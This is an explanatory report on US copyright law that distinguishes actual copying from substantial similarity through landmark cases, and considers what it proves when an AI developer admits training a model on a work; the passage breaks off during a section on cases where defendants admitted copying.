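# Substantial similarity and actual copying in copyright law, and what it proves that an AI developer admits using a work

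## What "copying" means in copyright law

Copyright gives the author of a creative work control over certain uses of it for a limited time. In the United States, it covers books, songs, pictures, films, computer programs and many other works from the moment the author records them in a lasting form. A copyright owner who thinks someone has copied the work without permission can sue for infringement.

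To win, the owner must show both that the defendant used the work and that the defendant took enough of what copyright protects. American courts have used the phrase "substantial similarity" for both requirements. When a defendant denies having seen the work, the owner has to argue from likeness on both points, so the double meaning is easy to miss. It is more noticeable in suits over generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request. Developers train these systems on enormous collections of existing works, and they often do not dispute that they copied the works to do so. Whether they used a given book may be settled before the suit begins, which leaves the parties to argue about what that fact proves.

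### What the owner controls

Under *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, only the copyright owner may reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it, or distribute copies to the public. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation, an abridgment or a film version. The owner also has rights over public performance and display, which are not relevant here.

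Each of a copyright owner's exclusive rights can be infringed separately. The U.S. House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act gave the example of a printer who infringes by making copies without selling any, and a shopkeeper who infringes by selling copies that somebody else printed. A reproduction has to last for "more than transitory duration", which the committee thought excluded an image held only briefly in a computer's memory. The committee also said that a derivative work has to incorporate some portion of the earlier one, so a detailed commentary on a novel, or a piece of music inspired by it, would not normally infringe.

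### A telephone book and the elements of infringement

The standard statement of what a plaintiff must prove comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in northwest Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 white-pages listings. Feist published directories covering much larger areas and offered to pay eleven telephone companies for their listings. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious ones that Rural had inserted to catch copyists.

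Feist had clearly copied Rural's listings, but it won. "Not all copying, however, is copyright infringement", Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court. A plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied "constituent elements of the work that are original". An element is original if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Rural had not created its subscribers' names, towns and numbers, and putting them in alphabetical order was not creative.

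Before the decision, some lower courts had held that copyright rewarded the labour of gathering facts, a theory known as "sweat of the brow". Under that theory, a later compiler could not take one word of an earlier book and had to collect the same information again. The only defence was not having used the book at all, so a defendant who admitted using it would have conceded nearly the whole case. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the theory because it contradicted the most basic rule of copyright, that nobody owns facts or ideas.

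### One short story and four people who use it

To distinguish the terms, suppose a writer publishes a short story called "Night Feed". In it, the watchman at a bankrupt zoo keeps carrying meat to the cage of a lion that died in the spring. The owner's daughter follows him one night, works out what he is doing, tells nobody, and starts leaving the meat out for him.

Four parties then use the story. A magazine editor (the reprinter) publishes it word for word without asking. A screenwriter (the reteller) moves it to a closed aquarium, turns the lion into a seal and writes all new dialogue, but keeps the watchman, the dead animal, the daughter, her discovery and her silence, in the same order. A novelist (the reader) reads "Night Feed" on a train, goes home in a better mood and finishes a comic novel about a tax inspector. A company (the developer) trains a language model on the story along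 with millions of other texts. All four could truthfully testify that they had used "Night Feed".

Reprinting a work is literal copying, which means reproducing the words, notes, code or image itself, exactly or nearly so. Retelling a work without taking any of its sentences is non-literal copying, which can also infringe. A U.S. House of Representatives committee wrote that even wide departures from the original infringe if they take the author's expression and not merely the author's ideas.

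The reteller's case therefore depends on where ideas stop and expression starts. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* excludes from protection any idea, process, concept, principle or discovery, however the author has described it. Facts are unprotected for the same reason. In the directory case, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that President Ford could not stop others from repeating the historical facts in his memoirs, but could stop them from copying his subjective portraits of public figures. Style is also unprotected, so anyone may write in short, flat sentences about lonely men, even if readers closely associate that style with one author.

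Under this principle, anyone may use the bare idea of "Night Feed" (a man keeps up a pointless duty out of grief). The full chain of particular events, with these characters and in this order, is much more likely to count as expression. No clear line separates the two, so a judge or jury has to decide how far the screenplay has gone from sharing the idea toward copying the expression. Most of the difficulty in non-literal cases lies in that decision, and an admission from the screenwriter would not make it any easier.

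### Actual copying and improper appropriation

*Feist* requires copying of original elements, which raises two questions. The first, actual copying, is a question of historical fact about whether the defendant used the plaintiff's work in making its own. Some courts call this copying in fact. The second, improper appropriation, is a judgment about whether the defendant took enough protected expression for the taking to be unlawful. Judge Jerome Frank separated the two in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a music case.

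Courts have kept the two issues separate but used the same term for both. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Rights of Reproduction and Modification*, a federal appeals court in California quoted Frank's two issues. It also held that a plaintiff without direct proof of copying could rely on the defendant's access to the work and on the two works being "substantially similar". In that passage, similarity is evidence that the defendant copied. A few pages later, the court used the same phrase for the test of whether the defendants had taken enough to infringe.

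This report uses "probative similarity" for likeness that serves as evidence of use, and "substantial similarity" only for the measure of improper appropriation. Strong probative similarity can exist without any substantial similarity. Rural's four fictitious subscribers were strong evidence that Feist had used Rural's directory, since Feist could hardly have found them elsewhere, but the 1,309 matching entries did not show that Feist had copied protected expression.

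Two works can also be identical without either having been copied. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of two poets, each ignorant of the other, who compose identical poems. Both poems are original, and each poet holds a copyright. Independent creation therefore defeats an infringement claim, because infringement requires copying from the protected work.

Direct evidence of actual copying can be an admission, a witness who saw the defendant working with the book open, or a computer log that records the file. Such evidence is scarce in ordinary disputes, so plaintiffs mostly rely on circumstantial evidence of access and probative similarity. Access means a reasonable opportunity to have seen, heard or read the work, and a bare possibility is not enough.

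The *Bolton* case shows how little evidence can be enough to prove copying. A jury found that Michael Bolton's 1991 hit "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" infringed a 1964 Isley Brothers song of the same name. Bolton and his co-writer never admitted to having heard the earlier song, which had never entered the top 100. The plaintiff presented testimony from disc jockeys who had played it in the 1960s, evidence of Bolton's professed devotion to the group, and a tape of the writing session on which Bolton asked whether the tune was Marvin Gaye's. Access plus similarity raised a presumption of copying. Bolton's side tried to rebut it with evidence of independent creation, including the same tape, but the jury did not believe them and awarded $5.4 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict but said it might not have reached the same conclusion on access. Forgetting the song would not have helped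 Bolton, because American courts treat subconscious copying as copying.

If the reteller credibly admits working from "Night Feed", nobody needs to prove access or search for telltale resemblances, and the case moves on to what the screenplay took. The reader's admission is much weaker. It shows that he had read the story, but not that anything passed from one text into the other, and comparing the two would reveal nothing taken.

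A defendant who has copied protected expression may still avoid liability through fair use, which the defendant must prove. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Whether the defence covers AI training remains in dispute. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, was still filing arguments against it in the New York litigation over OpenAI's models.

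### How a model learns, and the three places where a copy may sit

The developer's case requires some technical background, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) provides. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software splits the training text into tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks), and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the software compares them with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

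The Office uses the example of a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "people" after "There are few". Another book in the collection contains "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on that line makes "sights" more likely. Through a vast number of these small adjustments, the model learns general patterns of language.

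A language model generates text with the same computation it uses in training, but without adjusting its weights. The model receives a prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. This process never opens the file that contained *Pride and Prejudice*. Many image models learn by removing random noise from captioned pictures, but they too end up as a set of weights.

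A copy of "Night Feed" may therefore exist in three places, and each calls for its own analysis.

The clearest copying happens when developers prepare training data. They download works, move them between machines, convert their format, filter them, and load them onto fast storage before training begins. Most of those who wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office on the point agreed, or did not dispute, that these steps involve the owner's reproduction right. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. It is less clear whether the copies that exist briefly while the model processes a batch last long enough to count. The stored file of "Night Feed" is as complete and literal a copy as the reprinter's magazine page, but no reader ever sees it. It is an intermediate copy, made while building a product that may show nothing of the story.

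Whether the weights contain a copy is disputed. OpenAI told the Office that weights are large strings of numbers reflecting statistical relationships among tokens. Publishers pointed to models that had reproduced their works almost verbatim. The scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, explain how both descriptions can be accurate. A pattern that a model learns can be very abstract or very specific, and at the specific extreme, called memorization, the pattern is the training text. The weights can legally be a copy even if a person cannot read a story in them, because the statute requires only that somebody can perceive the work with the help of a machine, as with a photograph stored as numbers in an image file.

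The Copyright Office concluded that distributing copies of a model's weights infringes only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work. Using the work to train the model is "not enough". Courts need not follow the Office, and it released its report only in a pre-publication version. In mid-2026 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* that formal publication was possible again, after the Supreme Court left in place an order keeping the head of the Office in her post.

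The output is the last place copying can occur, and the one most like an ordinary copyright dispute. If someone asks the model for a story about a watchman and an animal, the result may reproduce "Night Feed", retell it, share only its idea, or be unrelated to it.

### Three things a developer might admit

A developer that says it "used" a work can mean different things. The narrowest admission is that it copied the work into a dataset. This proves actual copying for that copy, and because the file is complete, it leaves little dispute about substantial similarity, so the developer will have to rely on fair use or a licence. The admission does not prove that a model was trained on the work, because developers filter what they collect and keep datasets for later projects.

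A developer may also admit that it trained a particular model on the work. The details of that admission matter because training often runs in several stages, sometimes at different companies, and the U.S. Copyright Office warned that broad talk of "training" can obscure who used which data and for what. Even if the admission is precise and "Night Feed" did help to set the weights, they may still hold nothing of it that anyone could recover.

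For a later output, the admission proves at least that the developer had access to the story, and how much more it proves is open to argument. The writer can argue that every output uses "Night Feed", because outputs come from the weights and the weights come from every training text. The developer can reply that, by this reasoning, every output equally uses millions of other texts, including tax manuals, and that copying from a particular work would then have no meaning.

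The most specific admission is that the system consulted the work to produce a particular output. A model running on its weights alone has no step for looking something up. Many products now add one, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database or the web, fetches documents and gives their text to the model along with the user's question. A log of that process can show that a particular article was used to produce a particular answer, and actual copying is then hard to deny. But the answer may contain only a date or a name from the article, in which case the system has taken only unprotected facts, as Feist did from Rural's directory.

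## 1841 to 1997: How one phrase came to answer two questions

### From reprinted pages to borrowed scenes

Early copyright suits seldom depended on similarity, because the defendant had usually printed the plaintiff's own words. In *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), the publishers of Jared Sparks's twelve-volume edition of George Washington's papers sued over a two-volume life of Washington meant for school libraries. Its author, Charles Upham, had used Washington's own letters to narrate it, and 353 of the book's 866 pages matched Sparks's edition word for word. Nobody doubted that those pages came from Sparks's edition, so Justice Joseph Story only had to decide whether Upham had taken too much.

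Story ruled against Upham. He wrote that a copyist could infringe without taking the whole of a work, or even a large part of it, if he took enough to make the original noticeably less valuable. Lawyers now remember the case as the origin of fair use in America, but Story was also assessing improper appropriation, and he did not need similarity as evidence of copying.

Counting copied pages does not help when the defendant has reprinted none, as soon happened in disputes over plays. In Augustin Daly's play *Under the Gaslight*, a villain ties a man to a railway track and a woman breaks out of a locked shed just in time to free him. Dion Boucicault put a similar rescue into *After Dark*, with new characters and new dialogue. In 1868 a federal judge in New York, Samuel Blatchford, held that the scene infringed because the same events in the same order would give an audience the same experience.

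Film made the comparison harder still. Litman (2015) points out in *Silent Similarity* that judges in the silent era had to work out how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words. She thinks modern lawyers have forgotten that problem, even though they still study the best-known of these cases, a dispute over two comedies about quarrelling fathers.

### *Nichols*: how far a plot can travel

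In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Anne Nichols claimed that Universal had taken its film *The Cohens and the Kellys* from her Broadway hit *Abie's Irish Rose*. Judge Learned Hand assumed for the sake of argument that Universal had used some of the play's details. The only question left was improper appropriation, which he decided by comparing the two stories.

In the play, a Jewish merchant's son has secretly married an Irish Catholic woman. He introduces her to his devout father as Jewish, and the delighted father sends for a rabbi. Her father, equally devout, arrives from California with a priest during the ceremony. Both fathers disown the couple. A year later, each turns up at Christmas with presents, one for a boy and the other for a girl, and they make peace when they learn that the couple has had twins.

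The film's two families are poor neighbours who already hate each other, as do their dogs. The Jewish father inherits a fortune and moves to a grand house, then learns that his daughter has married the Irish policeman's son and had a baby. He disowns her. A lawyer tells him that the money belongs to the policeman and offers to keep quiet for a share. He refuses and walks through the rain to hand over the fortune. By the end of the evening he is drunk and has gone into business with the policeman.

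Hand's method starts from the observation that a play can be described in increasingly general terms by leaving out more and more of what happens. The most general description might be little more than the title. At some point in this series of abstractions, the description stops being the author's expression and becomes an idea that anyone may use. Hand wrote, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

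Applied to the two comedies, the method starts with a full account of the play, including the sham introduction, the interrupted wedding and the twins. That account does not fit the film at all. A looser account, in which two religious zealots oppose a marriage and their grandchildren reconcile them, still does not fit, because religion never appears in the film and the grandchild has nothing to do with the reconciliation. The account describes both works only when it is reduced to a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father, their children's marriage, a birth and a reconciliation. Hand thought anyone was as free to use that outline as the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

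Hand treated the characters the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, he wrote, a later writer might infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch closely enough, but not merely by writing a riotous knight who disturbs the household. Nichols's lovers were so thinly drawn that Hand could say only that they were "loving and fertile." The two Jewish fathers were both quarrelsome and fond of display, but those traits were a small part of either character, and the two Irish fathers were even less alike.

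A judge can use the method to find the most detailed description that both works share, but not to decide whether that description is detailed enough to protect. Hand admitted that the line would seem arbitrary wherever a court drew it, but said this was no excuse for not drawing it.

Hand also complained about the length of the trial, which he blamed on expert witnesses. Nichols had submitted a chart matching the emotions of characters in both works, such as "love" and "anger", but Hand found the labels too broad to be useful. He wanted judges to respond as a spectator would, and hoped courts would exclude experts from such cases altogether.

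### *Sheldon*: a borrowing that went far enough

Six years later, in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936), Hand reached the opposite result. Edward Sheldon and Margaret Ayer Barnes had based their play *Dishonored Lady* on the case of Madeleine Smith, a young Glasgow woman tried in 1857 for poisoning her lover with arsenic. MGM tried to buy the film rights, gave up after the film industry's censor objected to the play, and bought a novel about the same case instead. The resulting film was *Letty Lynton* (1932).

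No one could own the historical case, and MGM had bought the rights to the novel, so Hand looked for what the film shared with the play and could not have taken from either source. He found that in both works, a wealthy modern woman wants to leave a South American lover for a man she hopes to marry. The lover threatens her, he dies of strychnine in his own rooms, and a false alibi protects her from the law. The resemblance extended to individual scenes and how the characters behaved in them. In the terms of *Nichols*, the most detailed description that fit both works was still very detailed.

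Much of MGM's film owed nothing to the play, but Hand answered that no plagiarist can excuse the wrong by showing how much he did not pirate. MGM's writers also denied using the play. Hand thought they might honestly have forgotten what they took from which of their many sources, and he held that unconscious plagiarism is as actionable as deliberate plagiarism.

### *Arnstein v. Porter* splits the claim in two

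Ira Arnstein was a songwriter who sued most of the famous composers of his day, usually without a lawyer, and lost. In a 1936 ruling reproduced by GW Law, Judge Learned Hand noted that one alleged match appeared only if the listener took notes out of the accompaniment, raised them an octave and cut the result short. Arnstein then sued Cole Porter. The district judge found his story "fantastic", partly because it involved "stooges" acting for Porter, and dismissed the case without a trial.

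The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed that decision by two votes to one. Courts already required a plaintiff to show both use and a serious taking. The Southern District of California (1937), for instance, had required the copying of "a substantial or material part" and, close by in the same opinion, discussed similarity as proof of copying. Judge Jerome Frank (1946), in *Arnstein v. Porter*, separated the two requirements and gave each its own rules of evidence.

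A plaintiff can prove actual copying by an admission or by circumstantial evidence. Experts may testify on this question and may analyze the works note by note. If the works have nothing in common, no amount of access will prove copying. If the plaintiff shows access and some similarity, the jury decides whether the similarity is enough to infer copying.

The jury considers improper appropriation only after it finds copying. Frank reasoned that the law protects the income a songwriter earns from the public, so the jury must decide whether the defendant took so much of what pleases ordinary listeners that he wrongfully took something belonging to the plaintiff. Expert dissection of the music is irrelevant at this stage. Musicians may testify only to help the jury work out how lay listeners would react, and their own opinion of the music is "utterly immaterial". Frank thought juries especially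 well suited to this decision, but he accepted that a judge could end a hopeless claim early, such as one that Ravel's *Boléro* infringed "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling".

After listening to the records, the majority concluded that the similarities between Arnstein's songs and Porter's could not prove copying by themselves, but might do so when combined with evidence of access. One of Arnstein's songs had sold more than a million copies, so a jury that disbelieved Porter could reasonably infer that he had heard it.

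Without evidence of access, a plaintiff must show striking similarity, meaning similarities "so striking as to preclude the possibility" that the two people arrived at the same result independently. A long list of resemblances is not enough. In the Second Circuit's *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co.* (1946), the evidence neither established access nor ruled it out. A passage in the two songs matched, but the trial judge thought the sequence of notes too commonplace to exclude coincidence, and the Second Circuit accepted his finding. The plaintiff lost on actual copying, so the court did not have to decide how much a copyist might have taken.

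The copyright lawyer William Patry (2005) thinks courts should never have accepted striking similarity in place of proof of access, because it rescues plaintiffs who have failed to prove access and copying. His objection is fair when judges use "striking" loosely. But if two long works share an arbitrary sequence that neither coincidence nor a common source could plausibly explain, the match is evidence that the defendant had access. Refusing to draw that inference would help defendants who hide how they got the work.

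Judge Charles Clark dissented in *Arnstein*. He could find no shared run of more than five notes, and even those had different rhythms. He thought it anti-intellectual to exclude musical experts from the second question, and he warned that the ruling would encourage nuisance suits before juries that a clever performance could mislead. Later critics have agreed with him about experts. Lemley's *Our Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement* (2010) argues that the approach gets the proof "exactly backwards". Jurors can often judge whether someone copied, but they are much more likely to need help separating protected expression from common material, which is part of the question from which Frank excluded experts.

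Frank's distinction survived the criticism, but Arnstein lost the case. According to the Jotwell review of Shyamkrishna Balganesh's history of the case, the jury found for Porter. Balganesh suggests that Frank could have written a narrow opinion about actual copying, but wrote a sweeping one because he wanted to leave as much as possible to juries. Arnstein appealed again, and in its second *Arnstein v. Porter* ruling (1946), the Second Circuit agreed that there had been a genuine dispute over copying for the jury to settle.

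Frank recognised that the same resemblances could sometimes prove both copying and improper appropriation, and he called such evidence "double-purpose". He did not use "substantial similarity" as the name for both steps. But in a case without direct proof of copying, a jury compares the same two works twice, usually in one sitting. This probably helps explain why later courts came to use one phrase for both comparisons.

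### George Harrison and the song he had forgotten

*Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976) tested the first of those comparisons against a defendant whom the judge believed. George Harrison, formerly of the Beatles, had written "My Sweet Lord" around 1970. The plaintiff owned "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons. Harrison admitted hearing it in 1963, when it spent five weeks at number one in the United States, according to Judge Dorothy Nelson's opinion in *Three Boys Music Corp. v. Michael Bolton* (2000).

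Judge Richard Owen, sitting without a jury, broke the songs into two short musical phrases. "He's So Fine" repeats the first phrase four times and then the second phrase four times. Harrison used the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a passage of about the same length in place of the fourth repetition. Both songs had the same ornamental note in the same repetition. Each phrase was ordinary, but Owen found the combination highly unusual.

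He did not think Harrison had set out to copy, but concluded that Harrison's subconscious had recognised a combination that would work because it had already worked in a song he no longer consciously remembered. This was still infringement. The principle was older than *Sheldon*. Nelson traced it to a 1924 ruling in which Hand wrote that it is no excuse if a composer's memory "has played him a trick". A sincere denial is therefore evidence about where a song came from, but it is not conclusive.

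### *Krofft*: from copying to ideas

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, gave Frank's distinction a new meaning in a dispute over fast-food advertising. Sid and Marty Krofft had created *H.R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television show set on a fantastical island. McDonald's advertising agency discussed a campaign with them, told them it had been cancelled, then went ahead with the McDonaldland campaign and hired some of the Kroffts' former employees to build its costumes and sets. A jury awarded the Kroffts $50,000, and both sides appealed.

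Judge James Carter upheld the finding of infringement in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions, Inc. v. McDonald's Corporation* (1977). Bruce Boyden explains in Marquette Law School's *Grapes of Roth, Part II* that Carter objected to asking only whether anything from one work was recognisable in another, since that would protect ideas as well as expression. Carter proposed two tests to keep ideas and expression separate.

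The jury or judge first applies an "extrinsic" test, which compares the ideas behind the works by listed criteria such as the type of artwork, the materials, the subject and the setting. Expert testimony and dissection of the works are allowed. Carter gave the example that a statue of a horse could not infringe a plaster statue of a nude, because the two do not share the same idea. If the ideas match, the jury applies an "intrinsic" test to the expression, based on how an ordinary reasonable person would respond, without expert help. When the defence pointed out that Pufnstuf wore a cummerbund and Mayor McCheese a diplomat's sash, Carter doubted that anyone, least of all a child, would notice. McDonald's eventually paid more than $1 million, according to Santos (2011), in *Hindsight*.

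Like Frank's test, these use experts in the first stage and lay reactions in the second, but the first stage has a different purpose. Frank used it to find out whether the defendant had copied. Carter thought Frank must have meant copying ideas when he spoke of copying that did not infringe, so Carter made the first stage a test for similarity of ideas. This left no clear step for deciding whether the defendant had actually copied. Carter also applied the inverse ratio rule, accepting less similarity because McDonald's had easy access to the show. *Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022) argues that he confused evidence of copying with the measure of whether it was unlawful, a mistake made easier by courts' use of "substantial similarity" for both.

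The Ninth Circuit later changed what the tests measured. By 1990 its judges were comparing plots, themes, dialogue, mood, pace, characters and sequences of events in the extrinsic test, so they were already examining expression. In *Shaw v. Lindheim*, a case that year about a television script, the court acknowledged this and redefined the extrinsic test as an objective comparison of expression and the intrinsic test as a subjective one. A judge can now use the extrinsic test to end a weak claim before trial, while the intrinsic test stays with the jury.

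Nelson used this later version when she upheld the verdict against Michael Bolton. The Isley Brothers' expert had identified five shared elements, including the title phrase, a shifted cadence and a fade-out ending. None was protected on its own, but the jury could find that their combination was. The jury then applied the intrinsic test by judging the songs' "total concept and feel". That phrase came from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. According to Boyden's account, published by Marquette Law School, judges used it to sum up their conclusions about what was expression, what was similar and how much similarity was enough, without having to address each question separately.

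### *Altai*: taking the work apart first

Total impressions are less useful for computer programs, whose users may never see the code. *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) concerned a component that let a scheduling program run on different operating systems. A programmer Altai had hired from Computer Associates secretly brought that company's source code with him and used it to write about 30 per cent of Altai's version. When Altai's management found out, it assigned other programmers to rewrite those parts without the stolen code. On appeal, Altai did not contest its liability for the first version. The court had to decide whether the rewritten program still took too much of the original's structure.

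Judge John Walker of the Second Circuit set out a three-step procedure. In the abstraction step, the court works backwards from the code through its modules to the program's overall purpose, much as Hand had moved from a full plot to a theme. In the filtration step, it removes everything copyright does not protect at each level, including ideas, public-domain material, choices dictated by efficiency, and features that the hardware, the operating system or industry practice effectively requires. The court then compares what remains with the defendant's program and considers how important any copied part is to the plaintiff's work as a whole.

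Very little remained. The two programs requested similar services because the same operating system provided them, and the similarities in their general organisation were too simple and obvious to count. Altai won on the second version. Walker also let judges use expert testimony when deciding whether the taking was unlawful, since ordinary jurors could hardly be expected to assess program structure by instinct. Most other appeals courts followed him for software, as Balganesh and Menell note, though the Ninth Circuit did not. Frank's ban on such testimony was also weakening outside software. In a 1990 dispute over a choral arrangement, the Fourth Circuit replaced the ordinary listener with the work's intended audience, such as choir directors, and allowed expert testimony on how that audience would hear it.

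### The ordinary observer and the more discerning one

For visual works, the Second Circuit developed a simpler procedure. In a 1960 fabric case, Hand asked whether an ordinary observer who was not looking for differences would overlook them and find the same aesthetic appeal in both designs. But much of that appeal may come from something the plaintiff does not own, such as a traditional background pattern, so in 1991 the court told judges to use a more discerning observer in such cases. Judge James Oakes (1992), in *Laureyssens v. Idea Group*, wrote that this observer ignores the unprotected parts when comparing the works.

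How much to ignore is disputed. In 1995 the same court decided a case about children's sweaters decorated with leaves and squirrels. It warned against breaking a design into pieces, discarding the familiar ones and comparing only the rest, because a designer can make something original by combining familiar elements. A court that discards those elements before looking at the combination may also discard protected expression.

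Two posters for a village fair show how much can depend on the procedure. The first has a striped tent, a Ferris wheel, a brass band and red and yellow bunting, with a pig in a top hat juggling turnips in front. A rival artist makes another poster with the same attractions in similar colours and roughly similar places, but she draws everything afresh and puts a goose with an umbrella in front. She admits that she worked from the first poster, so actual copying is settled.

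Under *Krofft* as Carter wrote it, the posters clearly share an idea, because they are the same kind of artwork with the same subject and setting. Jurors then look at each poster as a whole. They might well find that two crowded, cheerful fairground scenes in the same colours have the same total concept and feel, and the rival could lose as a result.

The procedure from *Altai* leads to a different result. Other courts have applied it outside software, including to a line of wooden dolls, so it could plausibly apply to a poster. At the most abstract level, both works advertise a fair. At the next, they show its attractions with a comic animal in front. A judge would filter out both ideas, and then the tent, wheel, band and bunting, because fairground posters commonly include them. That leaves mostly the individual drawing of the pig and its turnips, and the rival wins because nothing in the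 goose resembles it.

The outcome now depends on whether the judge finds the first artist's arrangement of the fairground original enough to survive filtration. If so, the near-identical layout is again a serious problem for the rival. The more discerning observer test raises the same question, as does today's extrinsic test, which also leaves out unprotected elements. The procedures are closer than they were in 1977.

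### Latman gives the evidence its own name

By the 1980s, courts recited as settled law that a plaintiff could prove copying through access and "substantial similarity". They then asked again whether the works were substantially similar. The Third Circuit had pointed out the problem in 1975, remarking that "substantial similarity is not always substantial similarity", but it kept the term.

Alan Latman, a copyright professor at New York University, proposed a replacement term in a 1990 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. He pointed out that a plaintiff can prove copying directly, or by showing that the defendant had the chance to encounter the work and that the similarities make independent creation unlikely. Those similarities need not be substantial, and at this stage they serve only as evidence that the defendant copied. Latman called them "probative similarity" and kept "substantial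 similarity" for the second question, whether the copying was a wrongful taking.

A mistake shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the short story "Night Feed" states that a lion eats forty kilograms of meat every day, several times the true amount, and a later handbook on zoo-keeping repeats the figure. If the story had given the correct amount, the match would prove nothing, since the handbook's author could have found the number anywhere. The wrong number is strong evidence that he read the story or something derived from it. Yet copyright does not protect a number offered as a fact, whether or not it is right. Even if the handbook's author admitted taking the number from the story, that would only confirm the copying, and the story's author would still lose.

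Oakes adopted Latman's terms in *Laureyssens*, where the evidence of copying was much stronger than the infringement claim. Dirk Laureyssens had designed foam puzzles called Happy Cube, whose six notched pieces fit together flat or as a hollow cube. Idea Group released an identical puzzle called Snafooz and, after a complaint, acknowledged that someone had apparently copied it from a sample. It then hired Eric Brewer, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to design a new version, and gave him two of the old Snafooz puzzles. He wrote a computer program to generate pieces with edges six notches wide instead of five, and testified that he had played with the old puzzles but started the new designs from scratch.

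Idea Group could not dispute access, and Oakes found enough similarity in the shapes to raise a question about actual copying. Laureyssens still did not win an injunction. Any puzzle of this kind needs interlocking notches cut at right angles, and other inventors had patented flat-to-cube puzzles in the 1970s. His copyright covered only the particular shapes of his pieces. Oakes compared the two puzzles with the most alleged similarities. Three of the six pieces had something in common, but none was nearly identical, and the other three were quite different. He thought an ordinary observer would see two versions of the same idea, like two jigsaws that show the same flag but have different pieces.

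The standard treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, adopted Latman's terms and took the position that access has no logical bearing on whether a taking was unlawful, however well the defendant knew the plaintiff's work. "Actual copying" can therefore cover loose uses of a work. In *Mannion* (2005), a New York ruling about a photograph, the court included using someone's work as a model, a template "or even inspiration". Under a definition that broad, proof of use leaves most of an infringement claim undecided.

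### *Ringgold*: copying that nobody disputed

The clearest judicial explanation came from a case in which similarity was not needed to prove copying. Faith Ringgold's *Church Picnic Story Quilt* combines a painting of a 1909 church picnic in Atlanta with handwritten text and a quilted border. A museum sold posters of the quilt under licence. The producers of the television comedy *ROC* hung one on the wall of a church hall in a scene about a children's recital, without asking Ringgold. She happened to see the episode in 1995 and sued the broadcasters, HBO and Black Entertainment Television.

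The defendants in *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* argued that their use of a poster as set decoration was too slight to matter. Viewers could see some part of the poster nine times, for between 1.86 and 4.16 seconds each and 26.75 seconds in total. Judge Jon Newman (1997) acknowledged that it might seem odd to ask about substantial similarity when the poster itself was on the set, but he explained that the question makes sense once factual copying is separated from actionable copying. Factual copying requires only that the defendant copied something, while actionable copying requires taking enough, in both quantity and quality, to infringe.

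Newman treated quality mainly as a matter of whether the defendant had taken expression or only ideas. For quantity, he looked at how much of the work appeared and, because this was television, how well viewers could see it, given its duration, focus, lighting, camera angle and prominence. He briefly described factual copying as "probative similarity", which is not quite Latman's usage. Probative similarity is one way of proving factual copying, and Ringgold did not need it because nobody denied that the poster was hers.

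Newman watched the tape and found that one shot showed at least 80 per cent of the poster. The poster was slightly out of focus, but viewers could make out the figures, the pond behind them and the bold, flat style. HBO's lawyers argued that viewers could see only a vague painting that included Black people. Newman compared this to saying that a videotape of the *Mona Lisa* shows only a woman with a wry smile, and pointed out that the production staff had evidently chosen the poster because it suited the scene. He also noted that federal rules for public broadcasters set a fee even for artwork shown in the background. The court held that the use was enough to infringe unless the broadcasters had a defence, and sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider fair use.

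## 1983 to 2016: Cases in which the defendant admitted copying

HBO did not deny that Faith Ringgold's poster hung on its set, but the case still depended on how much of it viewers could see. Other defendants admitted more. A novelist testified that she took language from a history book, and she won. A sculptor sent a photograph to a workshop with orders to copy it, and he lost. Two software companies copied entire programs and had to rely on fair use. The outcomes differed mostly because of how much protected expression the disputed copy contained and whether the plaintiff was suing over the finished product or over a copy made while developing it.

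### A playwright's drafts and a novelist's research

In *See v. Durang* (1983), John William See sued Christopher Durang, claiming that Durang's play *The Actor's Nightmare* copied his own play, *Fear of Acting*. See wanted Durang's early drafts, which he thought might show borrowings that Durang later cut or hid. The Ninth Circuit held that the drafts did not matter: "Copying deleted or so disguised as to be unrecognizable is not copying." The opinion records no admission of copying by Durang.

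That sentence is wrong about actual copying, because a playwright who copies a scene into a draft and later cuts it has still copied it. It does make sense as a statement about improper appropriation. See was suing over the finished play, and nothing in the earlier drafts could make that play more similar to his own. The judges therefore compared the two plays. They found that ten of the alleged similarities were *scènes à faire*, stock scenes that follow naturally from an idea, here the idea of a surprised understudy. Seven were not similarities. The remaining five were not enough for substantial similarity, partly because See's actress feels humiliated by her incompetence while Durang's accountant mostly wonders what is going on.

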